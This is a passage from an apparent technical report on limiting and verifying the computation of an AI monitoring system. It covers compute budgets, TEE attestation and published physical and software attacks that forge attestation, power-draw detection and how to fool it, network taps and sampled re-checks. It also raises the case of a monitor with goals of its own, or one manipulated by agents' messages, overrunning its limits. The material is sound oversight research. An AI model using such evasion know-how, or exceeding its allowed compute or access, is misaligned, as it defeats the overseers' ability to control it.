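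Sending even these readings abroad could cause legal trouble. Xinhua (2025) reports that China's regulator based its demands to Nvidia on laws covering network security, data security and personal information. Huizenga's amendment would have the Commerce Department explain how its rules apply in countries whose data localization laws require certain data to stay within the country.

Other governments may not want an American-led system. Bernabei and colleagues cite France's AI Commission, which complained that President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, reinforced American dominance by slowing foreign development. Bernabei and colleagues expect that other countries building their own AI industries, including South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, might also be reluctant to join. A company in one of those countries could still adopt a compute budget for its monitor if its own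 regulator or a local auditor held the signing keys, but the chipmaker would have to be willing to let someone outside the United States sign the licenses.

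## Testing the protections and judging their maturity

A limit that holds against the monitor may fail against the company that owns the server. Before testing it, the auditor has to decide which attackers it should withstand. Four levels cover most of them:

- The monitor acts through software. It can run code on its own accelerators and use whatever network connections it has. An agent that manipulates the monitor can do the same.
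- An operator with administrator rights controls the operating system, can restart the server, and can install any firmware the server accepts.
- Someone with brief physical access, such as a repair technician, can open the server and attach a device using ordinary tools.
- A state with a laboratory can take a chip apart, rewire its circuits, or tamper with chips at the factory.

The example company's staff have administrator rights and can open the server whenever they like, so an auditor who doesn't trust the company needs protection against both.

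An attacker's willingness to get caught matters too. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from CNAS that separates attackers who will spend heavily but want to stay hidden from those who don't care if anyone notices. A company that hopes to pass its audit wants to hide any tampering, so a control that reveals tampering without preventing it could still deter the company.

Judged by their designs, the three controls should withstand these attackers:

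| Control | Monitor's software | Administrator | Brief physical access | State laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget, using the counters in today's accelerators | Partly | No | No | No |
| Compute budget, using Petrie's off-switch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it attacks many chips |
| Bound identity, using today's server TEEs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Restricted provisioning, using an allowlist and inspections | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

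Petrie's off-switch is the most ambitious of these, but nobody has built one. Ansari doubts that its security circuits can stay within Petrie's figure of 40,000 transistors. Experience with smart cards and payment terminals suggests that the circuits would need more space to resist voltage tampering and to prevent the chip's power use from revealing secrets.

The allowlist can't stop an administrator from sending transcripts to an unlisted machine, and an inspector may not find an accelerator in another building.

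A monitor might also gain a higher level of access than it was given. Rowhammer attacks read the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighboring rows change. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes one called GeForge, in which code running on a GeForce RTX 3060 took full control of the host computer. The researchers said the RTX 6000, a workstation card, was vulnerable too. Neither is a data-center accelerator, so this is only indirect evidence about the example monitor's chips. But the auditor shouldn't assume that a monitor without administrator rights will never get them.

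### The 2025 attacks on server TEEs

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the TEEs in server processors. Each used an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. TEEs encrypt their memory, but the encryption in current server processors is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. An attacker who watches the memory can therefore learn to recognize secret values without breaking the encryption.

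The attacks affected two Intel TEEs, SGX (which protects a single program) and TDX (which protects a whole virtual machine), as well as AMD's SEV-SNP, which also protects virtual machines:

| Attack | Processors | Equipment cost | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | About $1,000 | Secrets from SGX, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation, and AMD processors with SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Access to protected memory |
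| TEE.fail | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD |

The costs of WireTap and Battering RAM come from The Hacker News (2025), and the list of Intel processors comes from Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from secondhand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

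Researchers took the attestation key from an Intel machine that had all its security updates and that Intel's own checks rated fully trusted. With that key, they could sign a report falsely stating that any software was running inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's attestation, although it didn't require a key from an Nvidia chip. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine accelerator report from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, one a front end for a language model, without TEE protection and still passed Nvidia's check.

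The example company could do the same with its own server. The auditor's key server would receive valid reports and release the key to the monitor's weights. The company could then decrypt the weights and run the monitor on accelerators without meters.

The company might be able to steal the monitor's verdict key instead of forging a report. Chuang and colleagues also read a secret key directly from a protected program's memory on an Intel machine, and the verdict key sits in protected memory too.

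### How the vendors replied

Intel and AMD both replied that their TEEs aren't meant to stop physical attacks like these. Intel said it had described the limits of this memory encryption in 2021 and didn't plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of security flaws. An optional integrity mode on 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors offers some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no fix for Battering RAM, and took the same position on TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

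AMD has sometimes gone further than its threat model requires. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different flaw that can also be exploited only with physical access. But that flaw was in firmware, which AMD can update. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said it can't repair its memory encryption on existing processors through a firmware update.

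The replies are consistent with what the vendors had promised. Server TEEs protect a customer's data from other software in a data center, but the customer still has to trust the operator to guard the building. Chuang and colleagues found many applications using TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. An auditor who relies on a TEE in the company's own server room would make the same mistake.

New hardware won't solve this soon. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that an older version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. Chuang and colleagues add that the server version had to protect up to a terabyte of memory, compared with 512 megabytes before.

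In Sakurai's workaround, the organization that guards a server signs a certificate naming the server's processor. Anyone checking an attestation then also checks that the processor belongs to an organization they trust. In a prototype, this took about 5 milliseconds on Intel's TEEs. The workaround assumes that attackers can't get to the organization's machines, so it doesn't protect against an owner who attacks its own server.

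The simplest solution for the example company is to keep the monitor's server where company staff can't open it. The auditor or a cloud provider could host the server and sign the certificate. The company would then have to trust the host with its transcripts, since the host could carry out the same attacks.

### What a stolen attestation key can fake

An attestation is a signed message, so anyone with the signing key can forge one with any content. Someone who stole the key could certify the wrong firmware as correct, report a false meter reading, or attest that a monitor is running when it isn't. An auditor who learned of the theft a month later would have to distrust every report since the theft, because the forged ones would look exactly like the genuine ones.

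The damage is much greater if the auditor accepts any genuine processor. Suppose each server has a 0.1% chance of losing its key in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 servers whose reports the auditor would accept, the chance that at least one key is stolen is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and a single stolen key is enough to vouch for any number of fake machines. If the auditor accepts only one server, the chance is 0.1%.

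Sakurai explains why a list of approved processors still works when an attacker can forge reports. The manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to the processor it came from, so a key stolen from someone else's server would identify the wrong processor. The auditor's allowlist should therefore name the server's main processors as well as its eight accelerators. The allowlist would keep out every attacker except those who can get to the listed server, which includes the example company unless someone else hosts the server.

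A stolen attestation key does less damage to a budget that the chip enforces locally, because the key doesn't change how the chip checks licenses or counts down its allowance. An attacker with the key could falsify the chip's usage reports or move the monitor to another chip, but couldn't get extra computation from the metered chip. This is a good reason to have the chip enforce the limit instead of only reporting its use.

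### Attacks without physical access

Guarding the server isn't enough if an administrator can break the TEE remotely, which research from 2026 demonstrated on some AMD processors. Tom's Hardware describes an attack called Fabricked, which exploits how AMD's EPYC server processors route memory traffic while they start up. The attack, which the researchers said worked every time, gives a malicious host full access to a protected virtual machine's memory and can forge attestation reports.

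*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, cites another paper from May 2026 on extracting the secret seed behind a processor's attestation keys. That attack also uses only software, and affects the Milan generation of EPYC processors. An auditor should check whether the monitor's processor is vulnerable to either attack before relying on its reports.

AMD's *TDXRay* summarizes research on a less revealing attack, in which the host traced which parts of memory a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX was using. AMD considers such techniques already documented and outside its threat model, and recommends writing software so that its memory use doesn't depend on secrets.

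Researchers have published less about the security of the accelerators. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's confidential computing system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so the lack of a published key theft from an Nvidia accelerator is weak evidence that the keys are safe. Research that builds on these chips often assumes the keys are safe. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting the properties of AI models, treats the H100 as trusted and does not consider physical attacks or attackers who swap one GPU for another.

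*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's confidential mode now also encrypts the NVLink connections between GPUs. With Blackwell, a monitor too large for one GPU could have the same protection as one that fits on a single GPU, though it would still depend on the server's main processor to attest its software.

### Seals, sensors and enclosures

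Physical protections can reveal tampering, respond to it or make it more difficult. O'Gara and colleagues define each of these:

- Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector quickly and cheaply see that someone has attacked it. A seal across the server's case is one example.
- Tamper-respondent hardware reacts when it detects an attack, for instance by erasing its keys when someone opens the enclosure.
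- Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some of the relevant attackers. A manufacturer might embed a chip in a material that is hard to cut through.

Some researchers reserve "tamper-proof" for hardware that no relevant attacker could afford to break. None of the protections available for an AI accelerator seems to meet that standard. Attack tools are also getting cheaper, including the electron microscopes used to image a chip's circuits and the ion beams used to alter them.

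Cooling is the hardest problem for enclosures. Much of the existing research is about smart cards and other low-power devices, but an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts. The example server draws about 10 kilowatts, and an enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving an opening for a probe. A seal avoids this problem because it doesn't have to cover the vents completely.

Sealed hardware is the easiest to repair, because a technician can break the seal while the auditor watches, and the auditor can then apply a new one. Opening a tamper-respondent enclosure erases the keys, so the auditor has to approve new ones. If the chip is embedded in hard material, the company may have to replace the whole unit.

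How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the hardware responds when it detects tampering. Suppose an enclosure has one false alarm every ten years on average. A cluster with 10,000 enclosures would have 1,000 a year, or almost three a day. The monitor's eight accelerators, each in its own enclosure, would have a total of 0.8 a year. A single enclosure around the server would reduce that to one every ten years, but each false alarm would stop all eight accelerators.

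O'Gara and colleagues list responses to tampering as drastic as igniting a thin reactive layer on the chip to destroy its circuits. That might suit a stolen chip, but on a monitor, a faulty sensor could set it off and cause a long gap in monitoring. It would be better to erase only the keys, which the auditor can replace, and have a sealed spare take over.

Sensors also need power when the server is unplugged, or an attacker could disable them by unplugging it first. O'Gara and colleagues suggest backup batteries and a continuous power supply during shipping. An enclosure that derives its key from its own manufacturing variations avoids this problem.

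### Ansari's case for tamper evidence

Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as it makes cheating more expensive than complying for companies and well-funded private groups, and leaves evidence that inspectors can find if a state cheats. The model for this is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check whether countries have diverted nuclear material but can't physically stop them.

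Part of the argument is that laboratory attacks don't scale, because a state could rewire a few chips but rewiring thousands would cost too much. Ansari therefore thinks the more serious threat from a state is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing, which could affect a whole production run.

A monitor with eight accelerators is too small for its scale to protect it, but it is easy to inspect. Tamper evidence therefore still seems best for the example company, especially since the monitor keeps running if a seal breaks.

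Seals only help if someone checks them. If the auditor visits once a month, the company could attach an interposer the next day, steal a key, remove the device, and forge reports for four weeks. The broken seal would show that something had happened, but the auditor couldn't recover the decrypted weights. Unannounced visits and a camera on the server would reduce the risk.

### How close the mechanisms are to use

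In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms for AI governance on a four-point scale adapted from "technology readiness levels", which engineers use to describe how developed a technology is. The mechanisms that matter most to a monitor received these ratings:

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A functional prototype or a product in use exists | Physical inspection, cloud access control, cloud usage records |
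| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Attestation with commercial TEEs, chip registries, location checks in software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, attestation that resists determined attackers, off-switches, licenses that hardware enforces |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Limits on connections built into chips, approval of training runs by several parties |

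Inspections and cloud controls, which could help restrict provisioning, are the most mature. The compute budget is the least mature of the three controls because both the meter and the mechanism that stops the chip still need research.

Attestation has two ratings because its security depends heavily on the attacker. Commercial TEEs work well enough against other software in a guarded data center, but TEE.fail, one of the 2025 attacks, defeated fully updated machines with less than $1,000 of equipment.

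The ratings are one researcher's judgment and are not based on a survey of experts, though the lack of a public prototype supports the rating for metering.

Ansari also rates how well the mechanisms suit different kinds of governance. The example company's contract with its auditor is closest to what Ansari calls industry self-regulation, where companies adopt controls that the law doesn't require. TEE attestation and cloud access control fit that setting well. Mechanisms that need new hardware are effectively unavailable, because a customer with eight accelerators can't make a chipmaker change its design.

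### Why the timelines differ

CNAS estimates that development alone would take 18 months to 4 years, and expects the mechanisms to take another 4 years to become widespread. Ansari adds these together to get five and a half to eight years, which he rounds to six to eight or more. If work started in 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal for a "pause button" on AI training, sounds more optimistic. It argues that credible mechanisms already exist and calls for building the whole system now, citing a forecast that leading AI companies could cross dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. But it says some mechanisms, particularly those that modify hardware, aren't ready for deployment.

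Much of the disagreement is about when a mechanism counts as existing. The pause-button proposal aims to show that governments could intervene at points in the supply chain, and it counts a mechanism if someone has described it convincingly. Ansari requires a working prototype. Tamper-proof FLOP caps are a credible idea by the first standard but unfinished research by the second. An auditor needs the second standard because a mechanism that has only been described can't stop a chip.

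O'Gara and colleagues are closer to Ansari. They write that major changes to chip designs could take several years to reach production, and they prefer mechanisms that companies can add to existing chips. Their conclusions come from an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

Petrie's 2024 estimate of a few months was for firmware, which protects less against someone with physical access than a new chip could. An estimate is therefore of little use unless it specifies which attacker the finished mechanism has to withstand.

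The workshop also called for rigorous tests of TEEs and other existing components, because their designers had different attackers in mind. TEE.fail provided such a test 14 months later, and its result supports the more cautious timelines.

A monitor could have a hardware budget sooner than these timelines suggest. Most of the longer estimates include the years it takes for new chips to replace old ones worldwide, but the example company needs only eight chips. If a chipmaker released a metered accelerator after two years of development, the company could buy it right away. No chipmaker has publicly promised one, though, so the contract shouldn't depend on it.

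### An acceptance test

An auditor could test all three controls on the actual server before the monitor starts work. The auditor should work for neither the company nor the chipmaker, and should run the tests with full administrator rights. During the tests, the monitor should have access only to artificial transcripts, so that a failure doesn't expose anyone's data.

To test the compute budget, the auditor gives one accelerator a license for 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a tenth of its daily allowance. The license should last 1,000 seconds at the accelerator's sustained speed. The tester then runs matrix multiplications of known sizes, with separate runs for 16-bit, 8-bit and integer arithmetic, and compares the work done with the meter's reading. The test should also include attempts to reuse the license or install old firmware.

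To test the bound identity, the tester copies the monitor's disk to an unlisted server with the same model of accelerator and tries to start the monitor there. The tester also tries to pass off a genuine report from a listed accelerator as the unlisted server's own, as Chuang and colleagues did.

To test restricted provisioning, the tester connects a ninth accelerator to the server. The tester also puts a working cloud password in an artificial transcript and has the monitor's software try to use it to rent a machine. An employee then orders an accelerator through the company's normal purchasing process without telling the auditor.

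| Control | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Compute budget | The chip stops, or slows to the agreed speed, before exceeding its license by 5%, and does no further work at full speed without a new license |
| Bound identity | The unlisted server receives no weight key or transcripts, and other systems reject its verdicts |
| Restricted provisioning | The ninth accelerator receives no keys or transcripts, the rental request never leaves the server, and the auditor learns of the order within a day |

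The 5% margin is arbitrary, but the auditor should set some margin before the test. The budget test should also check that the agents' riskier actions wait when the monitor runs out of computation.

A test on one day can't show whether someone stole the server's attestation key earlier, so the auditor should also require that a host other than the company has kept the server sealed since the auditor approved its keys. Sakurai notes that when an organization installs a machine, it can reset some of the information used for attestation, which should make keys stolen before then less useful.

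No accelerator on sale today appears able to pass the budget test against an administrator. Until one can, the company could set the budget in software and make clear that it limits the monitor, not the company. The identity and provisioning tests are practical now, and the auditor should repeat them after every firmware update.

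## Checking the limit from outside the chip

An auditor who can't rely on an accelerator to enforce a compute budget could still find out afterward how much work it did, using equipment that the company doesn't control. This wouldn't stop an overrun in progress, but it would avoid relying on the accelerators' own meters or on attestation reports that a company with access to the server may be able to forge.

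Most research on such methods concerns agreements between states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how one state could check what another does with thousands of AI chips over several months. The checker has to confirm that declared work is what the owner claims, and that there is no undeclared work on known machines or in hidden data centers. They describe six layers of verification, each of which should cover all of this even if the others fail. The layers could apply to the example company as follows:

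| Layer | What it could reveal about the monitor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which model and software ran | Researchers keep finding flaws in them |
| Network taps | What text went in and what came out | They miss work that stays inside the server |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | When the accelerators were busy | They can't count operations precisely |
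| Whistleblower programs | Hidden or rented accelerators | Few employees may know |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in the company's account | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Secret purchases | A private auditor can't use it |

Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The other three layers need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against loyal accomplices.

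### Counting and sealing machines

The simplest check is to count how many accelerators are on and for how long. An electricity meter on the server's supply can show this. Baker and colleagues would then compare the total with the time the declared work should have taken:

hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × share of peak achieved)

On an ordinary day, the example monitor does 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One accelerator running at 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would take about 11 hours to do this. If all eight accelerators are on all day, the meters record 192 accelerator-hours, leaving 181 unexplained, even if the monitor spent them only waiting for transcripts.

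The auditor could make the count more useful by disconnecting seven accelerators and sealing their power connections. Like licensing only one accelerator, this would keep the monitor close to its budget at the usual speed, but without requiring a license or a meter on the chip. In an emergency, staff could break the seals and explain later.

This cap is loose because accelerators can reach around 90% of their peak on some work, according to Baker and colleagues. At that rate, one accelerator could do 7.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, more than twice the budget, and switching to 8-bit numbers could double that. The auditor would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

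### Measuring power

A power meter might also show how much work an accelerator did, since every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values in the calculation, the location of the data and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all of these. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from this relationship:

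power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A cheat can do the declared work in the most efficient way, let the auditor assume a less efficient one, and spend the difference on hidden work. The energy total alone can't rule out this much:

hidden operations = (declared operations × range of energy per operation + range of overhead energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation

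Suppose honest monitoring could take anywhere from 2 to 3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP, and hidden work in 8-bit numbers takes 1. Even with no uncertainty about overhead, the company could save 1.6 × 10⁷ joules on an ordinary day's work and use them for another 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, doubling the monitor's work without producing a suspicious energy reading.

Measurements on Nvidia A100s put the upper limit on hidden work at 116% of what the chip could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. This worst case combines conditions that a real cheat might not achieve together, but Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that hid at least 41%. With the tightest restrictions they considered, which include repeating the declared work under known operating conditions, the upper limit fell to 5.9%.

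The eight accelerators have a combined peak of 6.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day, and even 5.9% of that, 4.1 × 10¹⁹, is more than the monitor's whole budget. With seven of them disconnected, 5.9% of the remaining peak would be 5.1 × 10¹⁸, or 16% of the budget. These estimates are rough because the 5.9% figure comes from older chips, and a mostly idle monitor has less declared work that could conceal undeclared work.

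Power measurements are better at revealing what kind of work a chip is doing. Training repeats the same steps, which can give its power use a regular rhythm. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around a GPU's supply and recorded 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% when they disguised a light form of fine-tuning by mixing it with other work. A second test, which looked for each update to the model, raised detection to at least 98%.

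*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of cheating. The method learns what permitted work looks like on one particular chip, an Nvidia H200, and flags anything else. On the test day, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, eight accelerators would produce about 22 false alarms a day, although one alarm is far too few to estimate a rate.

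The recording of permitted work, which sets the detector's alarm threshold, is the weak point. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recording could make the detector miss a hidden training run completely. The detector still raised no alarms on permitted work, so nothing looked wrong. The auditor, not the company, should therefore run the approved software during the recording, and should probably make a new recording after each major update. The experiment also didn't test operators who adjusted their disguises to fool this detector.

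These results apply to hidden training. A monitor that exceeds its compute budget would more likely run extra inference. Reading staff email takes the same arithmetic as reading agents' transcripts, so the chip's current draw would look much the same.

### Recording what goes in and out

A record of network traffic could catch the extra reading that a power meter misses. The volume of data is a serious problem for large clusters, where Baker and colleagues estimate that one tap could fill a 1-terabyte drive in 10 seconds or less. It is much easier to manage for the example monitor, which receives only about 4 gigabytes of text a day, or 1.5 terabytes a year.

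*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a plan based on such records. The plan is meant for arms-control agreements between rival states that may each try to cheat or steal the other's secrets. One state owns the chips, and the other sends inspectors.

A network tap copies the traffic on the link between a group of AI servers and the outside world. It computes a hash of each batch of data, so the owner can't later substitute different data without changing the hash. The tap has fixed circuits and doesn't interpret the data. The owner keeps the data and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which job.

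Normally only hashes leave the data center, and they go to the inspecting state. Its inspectors can later choose some of these hashes at random, and the owner must provide the matching data to an isolated auditing room inside the data center. Computers there check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and look for rule violations. Only a minimal result leaves the room, such as the hashes of any suspicious data. A deliberate malfunction could still leak one bit of information, so the two states would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

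Cameras, sensors or vetted guards monitor the perimeter, the tap's cables, everyone who enters, and what they touch. The owner may require inspection teams to include people of diverse backgrounds who watch one another. Inspectors also take random samples of components for closer examination. Seals and secret keys in the hardware are only extra protection.

Neither state has to trust the other's chips. The owner gets a copy of everything the tap sends out and recomputes the hashes, so the tap can't add stolen secrets unnoticed. In the auditing room, at least three sets of computers from different supply chains do the same work. The owner trusts one set, the inspecting state another, and a third party the last. Nothing leaves the room unless all the sets agree. Both states need to inspect only simple parts such as optical splitters, which can be two glass fibers fused together.

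Cankaya prefers this to designing a chip that both states could trust, because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades on that problem and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The claim that this approach needs no mutually trusted chips is reasonable, but each state still needs a chip of its own that it can trust, and both have to rely on the guards and the installation.

Of the six layers, the draft builds on network taps and adds the repeated computation that Baker and colleagues pair with analog sensors. It doesn't rely on the accelerators' own security features. Parts of it have precedents, including stock exchanges that record their network traffic, but nobody has built or tested the whole system. Cankaya describes it as still at the design stage and leaves secure installation for later work.

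The plan doesn't scale down well to a single monitor. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% of the hardware it checks, and ideally less than 1%. The company's eight accelerators cost $240,000 at $30,000 each, and 10% of that, $24,000, wouldn't pay for a full-time guard. Cankaya thinks the auditing room could be as small as three server racks, but that is more equipment than the monitor has. Since the company and its auditor aren't rival states, they could probably settle for one tap and one computer in a room that someone else guards.

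A tap also misses work that stays inside the server. The monitor could save transcripts and fine-tune itself on them without sending anything over the link. As an optional safeguard, Cankaya proposes filling all the spare memory with random data and demanding pieces of it back at short notice, which leaves no room for another job. Fetching the pieces from a different server would take longer, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can detect the difference. A current probe could help because it is good at detecting hidden training.

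### Repeating a random sample

The traffic record shows what went in and out, but not whether the monitor did the work the company claims. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work ran, but a company could declare jobs the monitor never did and use the energy for something else. To check, the auditor can repeat some jobs on trusted equipment and compare the results.

Suppose the tap records 17,000 jobs in a day, one for each transcript. In 1% of them, the company has either left the job out of its manifest or described it falsely. If the auditor repeats 300 jobs at random, the chance of catching at least one of these is

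1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Three hundred checks would work about as well for 17 million jobs, so sampling suits large data centers. For the example monitor, 300 transcripts of 60,000 tokens total 18 million tokens. One accelerator could repeat that work in about 24 minutes, allowing for the extra computation that long transcripts need.

Above all, the calculation assumes that every job appears in the record. If the auditor picks jobs from the company's own list, no number of checks will turn up a job missing from it. Picking from the tap's hashes avoids this problem, but only for work that crosses the tap.

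The company also mustn't be able to predict the sample, so the auditor should choose it only after receiving the hashes. Each check has to be able to detect a false job. Rerunning the computation can confirm that a given text and model produced a given verdict, but somebody still has to notice that the text is an employee's email.

A training run that appears as one job among 17,000 has less than a 2% chance of being in the sample, even if it used half the day's computation. When jobs vary this much in size, the auditor should give larger ones a greater chance of selection.

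Smaller violations take more checks to catch. Reading all the staff's messages would add only about half a percent to what the monitor reads. If this extra reading also made up half a percent of the jobs, 300 checks would catch it 78% of the time, and the auditor would need about 600 to get back to 95%.

An honest repetition can also give a slightly different answer, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition affects the rounding. Cankaya would have the owner record the type of hardware, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the model handled at once. Only the last item changes while the model is running. With this information, a different machine should reproduce the result exactly. The machine that repeats the job shouldn't receive the claimed answer, because it could then copy it.

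Cankaya's backup plan is to replace the auditing room with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its private data. These proofs are still slow to produce. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The example monitor's transcripts are almost 30 times that length.

### Whether hidden cheating is easier to deter

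Such checks will never catch everything, but Cankaya argues that they don't have to. An attacker who doesn't mind discovery can keep trying until something works, whereas a cheat who needs to stay hidden can't afford to fail once. Cankaya takes this idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

Checking a sample of jobs works well against a company that goes over budget every day. If an auditor checks 300 jobs a day and the company falsifies 1% of its jobs, the company has about a 5% chance of escaping detection on the first day and a 0.24% chance of escaping for two days. If it falsifies only 0.1%, the auditor has a 26% chance of catching it each day, but a 95% chance over ten days. A company that is caught could lose its contract and its reputation, while the benefits of a slightly larger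 monitor would build up slowly.

Outside checking deters cheating less well if the company can blame malfunctions. Suppose cheating is worth $1 million. With a 95% chance of detection, a penalty of $1.1 million is enough to make it unprofitable. But if the company can explain away nine out of ten detections as software bugs, the chance of a penalty falls to 9.5%, and the penalty has to exceed $10.5 million. Cankaya recommends testing the system for typical false alarms beforehand and agreeing on how to investigate each mismatch. That would help, as long as the auditor isn't too lenient because the company pays its fees.

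Deterrence is weakest when an attacker needs to succeed only once. A company could copy a year of staff email in one night, and catching the company the next day wouldn't undo the copying. Cankaya acknowledges that attackers can rehearse on a replica, and the example company could do so by buying another server of the same model. An employee acting alone might keep the benefit while the company bore the penalty.

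There is even less reason to expect deterrence to work on the monitor. If the monitor has goals of its own, or an agent's message has manipulated it, the prospect of a later audit may not deter it. The auditor still needs a limit that stops the monitor in time, even if that limit is only in software.

### Accelerators at another site

None of these checks covers accelerators that the auditor doesn't know about. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, lists untracked hardware as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It notes that smuggled chips may not appear in financial or supply-chain records, and that a state with no hidden chips would still have to convince its rivals that it has none.

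Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. They might exempt anyone with only a few chips, so a ninth accelerator at the example company probably wouldn't count.

An auditor could track the text a monitor reads instead of tracking its chips. An unlisted cluster can't do the monitor's job without transcripts, which come from the agents' machines. Taps on those machines would record copies sent anywhere other than the listed chips, which would make an unlisted rented cluster much harder to hide. The taps wouldn't record staff email, which comes from other machines.

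Whistleblowers could reveal a hidden cluster that no sensor covers. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a violation. But one engineer and a person to pay for them could rent enough accelerators to run a second monitor, so the auditor would have far fewer potential informants.

### Who checks the checker

The auditor's machine could also be misused. It takes 24 minutes to repeat 300 jobs, which leaves it free for other work the rest of the day. It also needs the monitor's weights and some of its transcripts, including any passwords in them. The reasons for limiting the monitor's compute and restricting access to it therefore apply to this machine too.

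Sampling doesn't reduce the work much when a second auditor checks the first. If 1% of the first auditor's 300 checks were wrong, the second auditor would have to repeat about 190 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and someone would then have to check the second auditor's work.

Cankaya stops this regress by having computers from different parties do the same work and release nothing unless their results match. Baker and colleagues propose jointly guarded "trusted clusters", where the inspecting state provides and secures the computers while the owner supervises their use and restricts what information leaves. The example company could similarly let the auditor supply the machine and an independent host control its network connection, so that the machine could send out only a pass or a fail for each job.

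Computers can check arithmetic by comparing their results, but deciding what a job was for takes judgment. Cankaya suggests using language models as inspectors. These inspectors would also be monitoring systems, so a message in a transcript that manipulated the original monitor could manipulate the inspector too. Cankaya treats resistance to such attacks as an open problem. Using a different model from the monitor's and having a person read a few of the sampled transcripts would reduce the risk.

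The parties also have to believe the results. *The Closing Window* warns that states might come to distrust chip monitoring even if no one has subverted it. If that happened, they could try giving each other full visibility into everything the chips run before resorting to switching them off. This is feasible for a single monitor, because a second accelerator could repeat an ordinary day's work in about 23 hours. But the auditor would then have a system that reads everything the monitor reads, and the company would have good reason to want a limit on that system too.
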